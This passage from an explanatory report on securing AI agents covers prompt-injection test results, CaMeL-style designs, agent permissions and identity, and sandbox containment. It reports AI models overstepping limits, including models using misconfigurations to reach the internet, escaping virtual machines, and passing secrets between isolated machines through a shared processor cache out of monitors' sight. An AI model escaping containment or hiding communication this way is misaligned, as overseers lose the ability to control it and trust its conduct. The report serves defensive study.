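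Anthropic also tested coding agents with Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The attacker had trained on the same scenarios, which real attackers could not do. But it had trained only against models earlier than Opus 5, so an attacker trained directly against Opus 5 might do better.

The table gives the main results published between July and November 2026. The first six rows come from Anthropic and the last two from Reflection AI. The coding results are for models with extended reasoning switched on.

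| Test and model | Attacker's effort | Safeguards | Success per attempt | Success with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Opus 5 | Up to 15 known attacks | Off | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to 15 known attacks | Unknown | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Coding, Claude Opus 5 | 200 automated attempts per scenario | Off | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, Claude Opus 5 | 200 automated attempts per scenario | Input filter on | 0.18% | 4 of 40 scenarios |
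| Coding, Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 automated attempts per scenario | Off | 7.03% | 23 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 automated attempts per scenario | Input filter on | 2.09% | 15 of 40 scenarios |
| AgentDojo variant, Beam | One fixed message | Off | 3.1% | Not tested |
| AgentDojo variant, Beam | One fixed message | Added policy | 0.3% | Not tested |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is a big improvement on Opus 4.8, although the result is compatible with a true attack success rate of around 2%. The same article cited OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

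OpenAI has published less data that outsiders can compare. VentureBeat noted that its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. As a result, some of the best available figures on OpenAI's models come from a competitor.

### Why the rate per attempt can mislead

A persistent attacker can have good odds of success even when each attempt is unlikely to work. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is about 38% over ten attempts (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and more than 99% over a hundred.

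The measured figures were 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. The formula overestimates because the attempts are not independent. Some scenarios are easy to break, but others resist almost every attack, so extra attempts at those mostly fail.

Suppose a tester tries attacks across 100 scenarios and 5% of attempts succeed. If every scenario has the same 5% weakness, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts at each will break nearly all of them. If half of all attempts succeed in ten scenarios and none succeed in the other ninety, the rate per attempt is still 5%, but the attacker can never break more than ten. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the rate per attempt alone, so a developer needs to publish that rate, the share of scenarios broken after repeated attempts, and the number of attempts behind both figures.

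Which figure matters more depends on the attacker. A criminal who plants one text on a popular website gets a single attempt at each of many agents. At a 0.2% success rate, a page that 100,000 agents read would compromise about 200 of them on average, although a given text tends to work on most agents of one kind or on hardly any. Someone who wants one company's data can keep sending that company's agent new emails, so the figure for repeated attempts matters more.

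Both the competition and Anthropic's tests favored the attacker. Participants in the competition could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Real attackers have to guess more, and repeated failures may give them away. But a busy agent may read thousands of outside texts a day, so even a very low success rate can lead to successful attacks over time.

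### CaMeL: untrusted text cannot choose the actions

Training and filters both make an attack less likely to succeed. Developers using a third family of defences assume that the model will sometimes be fooled, and design the software so that a fooled model can do little harm. The best-known example is CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025).

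Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. An attacker has added text to those notes.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, and nothing else. It writes a short program: fetch the notes, extract Bob's address, extract the document's name, fetch the document, send it to the address.
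2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, runs the program line by line. The steps come from the user's request alone, so the attacker's text cannot add a step such as "forward all other files".
3. When the program needs a fact from the notes, a separate reading model extracts it and returns it in a fixed form, such as an email address. This model has no tools. The planning model never sees the notes.
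4. The interpreter attaches labels to every piece of data, which Debenedetti and colleagues call capabilities. They record where the data came from and who may read it. Anything the program derives from that data inherits the labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy written in ordinary code. A policy for email might let a document go only to people who already have permission to read it. If the check fails, the system blocks the call or asks the user.

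CaMeL needs the labels because separating the two models is not enough. Willison had proposed a similar split between a privileged and a quarantined model in 2023. With the split alone, planted text could still trick the reading model into returning the attacker's address as Bob's, and the program would send the document there. CaMeL's policy check finds that this address does not belong to a permitted reader of the document and stops the email. Because no model makes this decision, it does not depend on how persuasive the planted text is.

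On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks (the paper's first version reported 67%) with what Debenedetti and colleagues call provable security, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. The security is provable in the sense that it follows from the design rather than from tests against a sample of attacks. The guarantee holds only if the interpreter has no bugs and the policies forbid the right actions.

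A drop of seven percentage points is a small sacrifice for an assistant that handles payments or medical records. The drop would probably be larger in more open-ended work, because AgentDojo's tasks are fairly short and the user's request usually makes clear what the agent has to do.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six designs that use parts of the same idea. In the simplest, the model picks an action from a fixed menu and never receives the action's output. In another, the agent fixes its list of steps before it reads anything untrusted. A third gives each document to an isolated model that can return only a limited answer, such as whether a job applicant has a required licence. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft's related system, FIDES, tracks the flow of information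 and uses fixed rules to block these attacks.

### What the strict designs leave unprotected

CaMeL restricts what an agent can do but doesn't ensure that the text it reads is true. A planted instruction could still make the model that reads the text describe a terrible hotel as excellent, and the user may then book it. Debenedetti and colleagues put such attacks outside their system's scope.

Some tasks also require the agent to act on untrusted data. When a user asks an assistant to pay an emailed invoice, the account number has to come from the email. CaMeL will label the number as untrusted, but somebody still has to decide what the policy does with it. A strict policy blocks every such payment, and a loose one lets forged invoices through. The remaining option is to ask the user each time, but people who see many such requests tend to approve them without looking closely.

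Other tasks don't fit the design at all, because nobody can write the plan in advance. An agent asked to deal with whatever has come into an inbox can't plan its actions until it has read the messages. A coding agent reads an error message, decides what to try and then reads the next one. Its main tool is often a shell, where one call can do almost anything, so a label on the text of a command does little to help the policy decide whether to allow it. Most coding agents therefore still depend on training, filters and a well-built sandbox.

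Information can also leak indirectly. If a program loads a page from the attacker's site once for every unpaid bill in a folder, the attacker can count the visits and learn the number of bills without receiving any data. CaMeL has a stricter mode that blocks some of these leaks, but not all.

Finally, the guarantee holds only if the user's request can be trusted. If the user pastes an attacker's text into the request, the planning model will treat it as the user's own wish. The planning model can also write a bad plan without being attacked. The PocketOS deletion involved no planted text to label, so it would have gone ahead unless a policy had restricted that command.

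## Whose permissions should an agent have, and for how long?

An agent should have its own identity and only the rights its current task needs, and it should lose those rights when the task ends. NIST and the Five Eyes agencies both give this advice. Ordinary permissions still leave one gap, because two permitted actions that are harmless separately can cause harm together.

### Three questions about every request

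Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and the agent requests a payment of $3,200 to a paper merchant through the payment system. Authentication establishes which agent made the request. Authorisation determines what that agent may do, here whether it may pay this much to this merchant. Delegation concerns whom the agent is acting for, such as the finance manager who told it to clear the morning's invoices.

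The OpenID Foundation's complaint about shared logins also appears in NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026. If the manager gives the agent her login, the payment system authenticates her instead of the agent. The agent then has all her rights, which may include changing suppliers' bank details and approving large transfers. The system also doesn't record that she delegated the work, because it can't distinguish the agent from her.

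If the $3,200 goes to a thief, the payment will appear in the audit log under the manager's name, even if the agent misread an invoice or somebody hijacked the agent. The manager could also blame the agent for a payment she made herself. This arrangement lacks non-repudiation, which means that whoever took an action cannot credibly deny it.

The same problem arises, even without a shared password, when an agent runs on an employee's computer under her account, because every command it issues carries her name. A company can forbid its own staff from doing this, but a bank or shop has little control over the agents its customers use and may struggle to distinguish them from people. According to NIST, work on credentials that tie an agent to a particular customer is still at an early stage.

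### From a separate identity to revocation

The company first gives the agent its own identity. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend separate cryptographic keys or certificates for each agent, and a register of approved agents. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is missing from the register. Staff should also periodically compare the register with the agents that are running, because people start agents and forget about them. Each identity should link to the person or system responsible for the agent, so that a log entry names both the invoice agent and the finance manager.

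The agent then needs a credential for one task. Many agents use an API key, a string of characters that opens a service to anyone who has it. NIST points out that such a key doesn't prove who is using it, gives broad access to the service and often sits unprotected in a settings file or log. The company can instead use OAuth 2.0, an established standard for granting access, to issue a token that works at one service, for a stated purpose, for a few minutes. One extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows finer limits, such as one payment to one merchant. Another, DPoP, requires whoever presents a token to prove they also hold a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

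The payment system should check the agent's rights at every call, so that a right stops working as soon as the company withdraws it. ASD's ACSC and its partners want a central service to decide on each request, and the agent to supply fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before each privileged call. The check also has to sit outside the agent, and it gives a guarantee only if every action must pass through it. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) note in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an agent that consults the checking service voluntarily can also skip it.

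A sub-agent should receive fewer permissions than the agent that starts it. For example, a sub-agent that extracts the total from a PDF invoice needs access to that one file, but not permission to make payments. Developers of the Transaction Tokens specification are working on ways to carry the original grant along a chain of agents, so that permissions narrow at each handover. The Five Eyes agencies would also bar agents from changing their own privileges and require every delegation between agents to have an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

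Finally, the company must be able to revoke an agent's rights before they expire, including any that the agent has passed on. A short expiry is a useful backstop. A 15-minute token stops working within 15 minutes even if nobody notices that the agent has been compromised or one service misses the cancellation.

A company can revoke an agent's credentials only if it knows the agent has them. NIST warns that even a strictly limited agent may find orphaned credentials, which nobody uses or maintains any more, and use them to gain further access. Tighter limits on the tokens of OpenAI's agents would not have made the secrets those agents read in July any less useful. The company's other keys also need narrow scopes and short lifetimes.

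### The invoice agent before and after

Suppose the company pays about 20 small invoices a day, worth $30,000 in total, from an account that holds $2 million. The table compares an agent that uses the finance manager's login with one that receives a new token for each invoice. The figures are invented, but a deployer can do the same calculation for any agent that spends money.

| | Finance manager's login | Agent's own identity and tokens |
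|---|---|---|
| Read | All financial records | One invoice, its purchase order and the supplier's record |
| Write | Any record, including suppliers' bank details | The invoice's payment status |
| Pay | Any bank account | The account already on file for that supplier |
| Spending limit | None | The invoice amount, up to $5,000, and $40,000 a day across all invoices |
| Expiry | When the manager changes her password | On payment, or after 15 minutes |
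| Largest loss from one stolen credential | $2 million | $5,000 |
| Largest loss in a day from a hijacked agent | $2 million | $40,000 |

The limits reduce the largest one-day loss by a factor of 50. This reduction comes mainly from the daily limit. The short expiry contributes little, because a hijacked agent can keep requesting new tokens. The payment system has to enforce the daily limit by adding up everything the agent has paid, because a limit written only into each token would start again from zero with the next one. If nobody notices the hijacking for three days, the loss could reach $120,000.

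Keeping the agent away from bank details limits who can receive a fraudulent payment, a benefit the dollar figures don't show. An attacker can send money only to existing suppliers, so to receive it he would have to be one or have already corrupted a supplier's record by other means. The restriction also deals with the emailed account number that CaMeL's policies could label but not verify. The agent may read the number, but it can't pay a new account until an employee has checked the number with the supplier and changed the record.

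In return, somebody has to handle every invoice above $5,000. The calculation also covers only money. A hijacked agent could still leak the invoices it reads, and a competitor might gain more from seeing the prices in them than a thief would from stealing the payments.

It is unclear how many real agents resemble the first column. ASD's ACSC and its partners write that organisations often grant permissions too broadly, and NIST calls credential sharing common, but neither gives a figure. A sound measurement would compare the rights each agent holds with the rights it used over several months. Kaptein and colleagues cite a KPMG survey in which 75% of large-enterprise leaders named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for deploying agents, but that figure doesn't show how much access their agents have.

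### NIST's work on agent identity in 2026

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example security systems from commercial products. On 5 February it proposed a project on agent identity in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The project would apply existing standards, including OAuth 2.0, to agents inside companies, possibly office assistants, security agents and agents that develop software. It would initially leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not yet address the bank's problem with its customers' agents.

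Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. They also asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and how to make its log tamper-proof and tie each entry to a human authorisation. Later that month, NIST described a wider programme in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, with agent security and identity as one of its three pillars.

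The concept paper received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST used these responses in its August post about bad habits. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. These guidelines apply well beyond agents.

On 27 October it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Under these principles, every agent has an accountable identity, separate from those of the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record that it cannot alter. The principles also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. CaMeL relies on a similar separation.

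According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by mid-November the centre had released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and was still inviting feedback. It had not yet published the planned end product, a practice guide with example systems built in NIST's laboratories. Biometric Update reported that NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. A vendor that advertises agent identity "in line with NIST" can therefore point to principles but not to a tested NIST design.

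### When permitted actions add up to a forbidden one

A communications assistant may need to read a confidential merger plan to brief the board, and to post press releases on the company's website. If it reads the plan and then posts the contents, ordinary access control will approve both steps, because the agent has permission for each. As with the email assistant, removing one of the permissions would solve the problem, but the agent could then do only half of its job.

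Kaptein and colleagues propose policies that apply to the whole sequence of actions, which they call the path. Each step in a path consists of a type of action, its input and its output. Before the agent takes another step, a policy calculates

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

where

- A is the agent's identity, with whatever the organisation has registered about it
- P is the path so far
- s\* is the action the agent proposes to take next
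- Σ is a record that all the organisation's agents share, such as which of them have opened which kinds of data.

In this scheme, a policy returns the probability that a proposed action would violate it. The same inputs must always give the same number, so that an auditor can reproduce any decision. An ordinary permission is a special case that ignores the path and returns 0 if the action is on the agent's list of allowed actions and 1 if it isn't. A written instruction to the model doesn't count as a policy, because it makes bad paths less likely but can't stop them.

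Their policy against data leaks shows why the agent's path matters. The organisation labels its data by sensitivity, for example from 0 to 5. When an agent proposes to send something outside, the policy divides the highest label the agent has accessed by the top of the scale. If the agent has read only public material labelled 0, posting a press release scores 0. After it opens a merger plan labelled 4, the same post scores 4/5, or 0.8.

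The shared record matters when different agents carry out the steps. For example, banks keep staff who advise on deals apart from staff who trade. If an advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then passes a task to a trading agent, the two can breach that separation even though each stays within its own permissions. Only a record that covers both agents can reveal the breach.

Software that enforces several policies combines their scores into one:

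v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If a second policy gives the post a score of 0.1, the total is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. The organisation decides which totals let an action through, which pause it for a warning or a person's approval, and which end the task. Kaptein and colleagues describe the overall aim as getting the most useful work from all the agents while keeping the expected number of violations below a chosen limit. The aim includes useful work because otherwise the best policy would be to block everything.

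The formula gives the true chance of at least one violation only if the policies' risks are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, which might block an action that no policy would block on its own. If all ten are measuring the same risk, the real probability may still be close to 0.1. Kaptein and colleagues recognise that scores build up this way, and suggest only logging each new policy's results at first, before letting it block anything. They also acknowledge that the scores in current systems are often severity ratings that nobody has checked against actual violation rates.

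Enforcement should need little computing power. The software can keep a short summary of the path, such as the highest sensitivity so far, whether a person has approved the task and how many steps the agent has taken, instead of rereading the whole path at each step. Updating the summary takes the same time however long the path is, and the work of checking policies grows in proportion to their number. Kaptein and colleagues expect that checking between ten and a few hundred policies would add a delay that is modest compared with the time the model takes to run. However, they ran no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a product of this kind.

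The other drawbacks are probably greater. Staff have to label the data and keep the labels current. If the policy software fails, the organisation must either halt every agent or let them all run unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues recommend halting them wherever regulation requires the control. The audit trail will also contain copies of the sensitive data it is meant to protect.

The leak policy also blocks harmless work. Once the assistant has opened the merger plan, every later post in that task scores 0.8, even a notice about holiday opening hours. CaMeL's labels follow each piece of data, so it could let the notice through, but only in tasks that the model can plan in advance. Both approaches work less well with agents that write code. If the assistant writes one script that reads the plan and posts it, the policy software may record only a single step called "run code", and a sandbox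 then has to prevent the leak.

A small experiment supports the case for rules about combinations. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested three ways of enforcing such rules on 20 scenarios, some with one action and some with a risky sequence. With the full set of rules, all three classified every scenario correctly. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed the rules about combinations and about whether a tool's effects matched its description. The researchers wrote both the rules and the scenarios, so a perfect score on 20 cases is weak evidence that the rules would catch sequences nobody anticipated.

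### Do narrow permissions make agents useless?

Companies buy agents because agents can work out for themselves how to complete a task, and a tight list of permitted actions may block the method that works. If employees then have to step in every few minutes, they will go back to giving the agent their own login.

In *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback for two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent. Their software observed 60 normal runs of each and learned which inputs each tool usually receives, in what order the agent uses its tools and how long the work takes. It then enforced those patterns as permissions. In tests on new runs, it wrongly blocked 8 of 80 legitimate runs and missed 2 of 20 that broke the rules. About half of the wrongly blocked runs had inputs or processing times far beyond the normal range. In six more legitimate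 runs, the model invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools, and the software flagged those errors.

Losing one run in ten would be tolerable for the invoice agent, since an employee would have two extra invoices a day to handle. It would be much worse for an agent whose runs each take hours. The test included only 20 violations, so the true share of violations missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

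A person also needs to check permissions that software learns from past behaviour. The method assumes that nobody attacks the agent during the learning period. When Abaev and colleagues learned rules from only ten runs, the rule for writing files accepted practically any text. They also give a sample rule meant to confine an agent to certain text files in two folders, but as printed, its last alternative matches any text file whose path contains no spaces.

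CaMeL reduced task completion by a similar amount, also on fairly short, well-defined tasks. None of these tests covers an agent that spends a day on an open-ended problem, where the objection is strongest. Ravindran and Deochake found a related difficulty when they screened 16 tools before use. Examining the tools' source code exposed more dangerous behaviour, but it also led their software to reject more tools that were powerful but harmless.

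The evidence supports narrow permissions for routine jobs. For open-ended ones, a deployer can start with narrow permissions and widen them as it learns from the logs what the agent needs. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend this phased approach. The agent can also request an extra permission for a single step. Software can grant low-risk requests automatically, leaving people to judge the few that could do serious damage.

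## How can an agent be kept inside the systems it is meant to use?

Permissions bind an agent only where a system checks them. An agent that runs its own code may reach a service that doesn't check permissions, or one whose checks have a flaw, so a deployer also has to limit what the agent can reach. Security engineers layer these limits so that an agent that gets past one still faces the next. Inexpensive, ordinary layers remove much of the risk in routine work. Developers spent heavily in 2026 on confining models with strong hacking ability, but they still can't show that the confinement will work.

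### The layers, from the inside out

When a coding assistant downloads a project and runs its setup program, the innermost layer of isolation is usually a container, which gives the program its own view of files and running processes so that it can't see the rest of the disk. This stops most accidents and simple malicious code. But the containers on a machine normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so the isolation works only if the kernel has no flaw the program can use. It also fails if someone has given the container extra rights or attached a sensitive folder to it for convenience.

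A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Code that takes over this kernel controls only the simulated computer. To reach the host computer, it would also have to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines, had a flaw that let a container's user take full control of the virtual machine. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that, according to the security notice, the flaw was not known to expose the host computer or other containers. This protection works only if the hypervisor and the virtual disks and network cards it supplies are secure.

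A firewall at the network boundary limits the agent's outgoing traffic to a short list of permitted addresses (egress control). It should run outside the sandbox, so that code that has taken over the sandbox can't rewrite its rules. The firewall can then stop stolen data from leaving even after the container and virtual machine have failed. This works only if the list is correct, and ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an outdated one can give an agent unintended access. It also fails if a permitted address forwards traffic to a forbidden one.

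A deployer can separate test systems from production systems by giving the agent a test database, test accounts and passwords that don't work in production. A mistake might then take a morning to fix, but it wouldn't destroy the company's records. This protection works only if nothing links the two sides, such as a production password that someone left in a test file. The separation might have saved PocketOS's database, and the company could have restored the deleted data from backups kept under an account the agent couldn't reach.

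Finally, each agent needs its own storage, which the deployer erases when the task ends. Otherwise one agent's files, including any planted instructions, can reach the next agent. This works only if the agents share no other location they can write to.

Several layers are much stronger than one if they fail independently. Suppose each of two firewalls has a 10% chance of containing a gap that the agent finds. If the gaps are unrelated, the chance that both firewalls fail is 1%. But if one management system controls both, and has a 5% chance of containing a mistake that opens both, the chance rises to about 6% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), and most of the second firewall's benefit is lost.

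Even when controls are independent, an agent can break one, keep what it has gained and start on the next, unless somebody notices in between. OpenAI is therefore too optimistic when it argues that independent controls force agents to get past all of them at once.

### Why "no internet access" is seldom literally true

Most agents can't work in a sandbox with no connections. The model usually runs on a different computer, so the agent's software has to contact it at every step. Agents doing coding tasks need to download software packages. Staff need logs and performance figures to see what the agent is doing, and the services that hold them have to check who is connecting. When people say an agent has no internet access, they usually mean that it can't contact public addresses directly.

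A sandbox's isolation depends on where its permitted services can connect. Before July, OpenAI's sandboxes got packages from a mirror, which keeps copies of public packages, and some could also read the web through a centrally controlled cache. OpenAI intended the mirror to reduce direct outside contact and make installation more reliable. But a mirror that fetches missing packages on request needs its own internet access. The sandbox is then only as isolated as the mirror, so staff have to secure the mirror as part of the boundary.

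A deployer can avoid this by installing packages before the agent starts, or by loading approved packages into a mirror with no outside connection. The data diode that Keirstead recommended could carry packages in or logs out, but not the two-way exchange with the model.

After the July break-in, OpenAI reduced the number of connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication services. It then had AI agents search its training environments for weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. According to a company post quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services". A service that carries only logs therefore needs the same scrutiny as one that carries web pages.

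OpenAI now trains its most advanced models in what it calls an "offline world" of saved and indexed web pages. Agents still have browsers and code environments but can't reach live websites, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. A form that an agent submits in training therefore can't reach a real government office. The restriction presumably also makes training less realistic, since saved pages can't respond in every way a live site would.

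Many outsiders asked why developers didn't simply disconnect the models from the internet. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer answered in September that training draws on many different resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in places such as Iowa. He doubted that the safety gain would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

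Adler's objection applies to disconnecting the whole data centre. OpenAI has chosen the less drastic step of taking the models off the live web while keeping the outside connections that staff need to run and monitor experiments.

### Shared storage can join separate agents

Any place where one agent can write and another can read is a channel between them, whatever its purpose. If 1,200 agents work in separate sandboxes but can all write to one service, that service connects about 720,000 pairs of agents (1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2).

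An isolated agent starts from nothing, and its discoveries are lost when its run ends. Agents that share storage can divide the work, keep what earlier agents found and continue from there. OpenAI believes this sharing took the July agents well beyond what any one of them might have achieved alone. A developer that tests one agent in one sandbox will therefore underestimate what a thousand connected agents can do.

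Developers can keep agents inside their intended systems by making shared services read-only for them and giving each run its own storage. Taking away a shared password helps only if the service also refuses writes from anyone without a password. Agents that need to cooperate can use a dedicated channel that staff can log and close. Engadget reported that OpenAI now limits communication to authorised agents.

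Ordinary companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. In the Five Eyes scenario about a support-ticket agent, an attacker compromises one component and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because nobody has separated their environments.

Agents that share no storage or network may still share hardware. In one OpenAI experiment, models in separate virtual machines exchanged test secrets through the cache of their shared processor, according to Diario TI. Giving each high-risk agent its own physical computer would close this channel but would cost much more. OpenAI instead added checks to its monitoring, so it relies on detecting the communication.

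### What OpenAI has repaired

Besides better monitoring and alerts, the August technical report set out three kinds of infrastructure repair:

- **Network and access protections.** OpenAI would limit outbound traffic to approved destinations, including indirect routes through shared services. High-risk work could use only a cached internet service. Firewalls would enforce these limits independently, and sandboxes would be unable to change them.
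- **Confined execution.** High-risk code would have to run in virtual machines, with one set of network limits at the sandbox and a separate set around the whole cluster.
- **Regular automated security testing.** OpenAI's own models would keep searching for gaps, because production systems change quickly and several harmless-looking changes can combine to open one.

The report listed these as "changes made", but much of the wording described unfinished work. For example, OpenAI "is narrowing" network access and "is developing" the testing tools.

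The offline world was in place by September, but on 20 September a research model used a misconfiguration to get limited access to the outside internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, added blocks at two independent layers, and restricted DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to approved domains and types of request. Training resumed on 1 October.

While its frontier model training was paused, OpenAI ran a red-teaming campaign that used hundreds of billions of tokens. AI agents with access to source code and configuration details attacked isolated copies of the company's infrastructure. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigurations in OpenAI's own services. OpenAI patched software, tightened network limits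 and notified the vendors.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reported stronger containment for training and evaluation. The company has removed live internet access from all frontier training and most evaluation. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), it said it had also reserved computing power for continuous red-teaming. The red-teaming results now form part of its safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to decide whether training can proceed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from 18 November, lists sandboxing alongside alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

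### What Anthropic has repaired

Anthropic admitted on 31 August that its security tests had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. By then it had moved high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes and was using pre-release models to attack its virtual machines and find weaknesses.

Anthropic had begun other work in April. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, retired some shared internal services and made the remaining services verify each other's identity. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The company says this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

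Anthropic also searched the records of its recent internal tests. It found no run in which a model had broken through its sandbox, but it found misconfigurations that models had used. None of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox, and the company was still fixing them when it published. By then, internal hacking tests and most training had resumed, but some high-risk training environments remained paused until staff could review them by hand.

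In October Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet, about two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy. Anthropic has published less than OpenAI about how its repaired sandboxes performed under attack, so the two programmes are hard to compare.

### Test environments that contractors run

Developers pay outside companies to test their models, and often switch off safeguards for these tests. The contractor builds the sandbox, so the developer's firewalls give no protection if the contractor leaves a connection open. In the July cases, Anthropic and its partner had different beliefs about the same environment.

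Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and its only outside connection should be to the model. The keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox. The contractor should verify this configuration before every evaluation.

Before the runs begin, the contractor should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading its configuration and then by trying to get out. This test should be closely supervised, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The contractor should also confirm that each task has a solution, since agents faced with an impossible task often look for other ways to finish it.

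The prompt should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if somebody has left a connection open. If the prompt instead says "You do not have internet access", an open connection makes that false, and the model may conclude that the real computers it finds are part of the exercise.

These rules are sensible, and Anthropic says it follows them too. Their weak point is enforcement. Anthropic relied on its partners' commitments when it resumed external tests, and it doesn't say in its post that it inspects their environments. It could withhold access to the model until the contractor sends the results of a connection test run that day, which would take little effort.

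In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about the July cases, US Representative Casar's office complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's account partly supports this criticism, because the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact.

A complete ban on internet access would rule out some useful tests. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 a live connection, and an evaluator may need one to learn how a model behaves on real networks. For such cases, Anthropic proposes to work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its permitted scope. This is reasonable for a contractor, but an independent evaluator may be less willing to let the company it is assessing help set the test conditions.

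### What the layers cost

A small company's coding agent is most likely to cause harm by making a mistake or following a planted instruction, but a developer testing agents' hacking ability has to expect many agents at once to search deliberately and persistently for gaps in the controls. The small company's costs below are rough estimates.

| Layer | Small company with a coding agent | Developer testing a model with strong hacking ability |
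|---|---|---|
| Container | Free; stops most accidents | Too weak alone |
| Virtual machine | Cheap to rent; strong against ordinary malicious code | Essential, but red-teaming agents have escaped from some |
| Network boundary | Hours to set up, then some upkeep; strong if permitted services don't forward traffic | Two independent sets of limits and an offline web; expensive, and still needs constant testing |
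| Test and production | Days of work; prevents the costliest mistakes | Separate clusters and credentials; slows research |
| Agent storage | A new disk for each task; almost free | No shared writable services, and possibly separate hardware |

The small company should first separate production systems and backups, then list the permitted addresses. A second firewall or its own red team would help it much less. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that stricter research security had brought "great cost and delays", and few deployers could justify similar measures for an agent that fixes web pages.

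But small companies depend on other people to repair the software in each layer. OpenAI's testing revealed a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression library. Brotli's maintainers had corrected the code in February, before anyone knew that the flaw was a vulnerability, but they didn't release a corrected version until 21 October. Even a company that installed every update promptly would have remained exposed for about eight months after the correction. According to Diario TI, researchers at Imperva reported a working attack on a popular program that includes Brotli the day after the release.

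### What developers have not yet shown

The Tribune reported that OpenAI says its red team found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting it. This does not rule out harder routes, or routes that the monitors would detect only after an agent had used them. OpenAI had also tested and validated its sandbox before July.

The agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on. This may be because few remained, or because these models had found all they could. Planting known flaws and counting how many the agents miss would help show which explanation is right. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that nobody knows about today, so a sandbox that contains the current model may fail to contain a model being trained inside it.

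A record with no escapes is also weaker evidence of containment than it looks. If 10,000 independent runs produce no escape, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million similar runs would produce about 300 escapes. This calculation doesn't hold if the agents can share what they learn, because the runs are then not independent.

No one outside OpenAI has confirmed the main repairs either. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to Diario TI.

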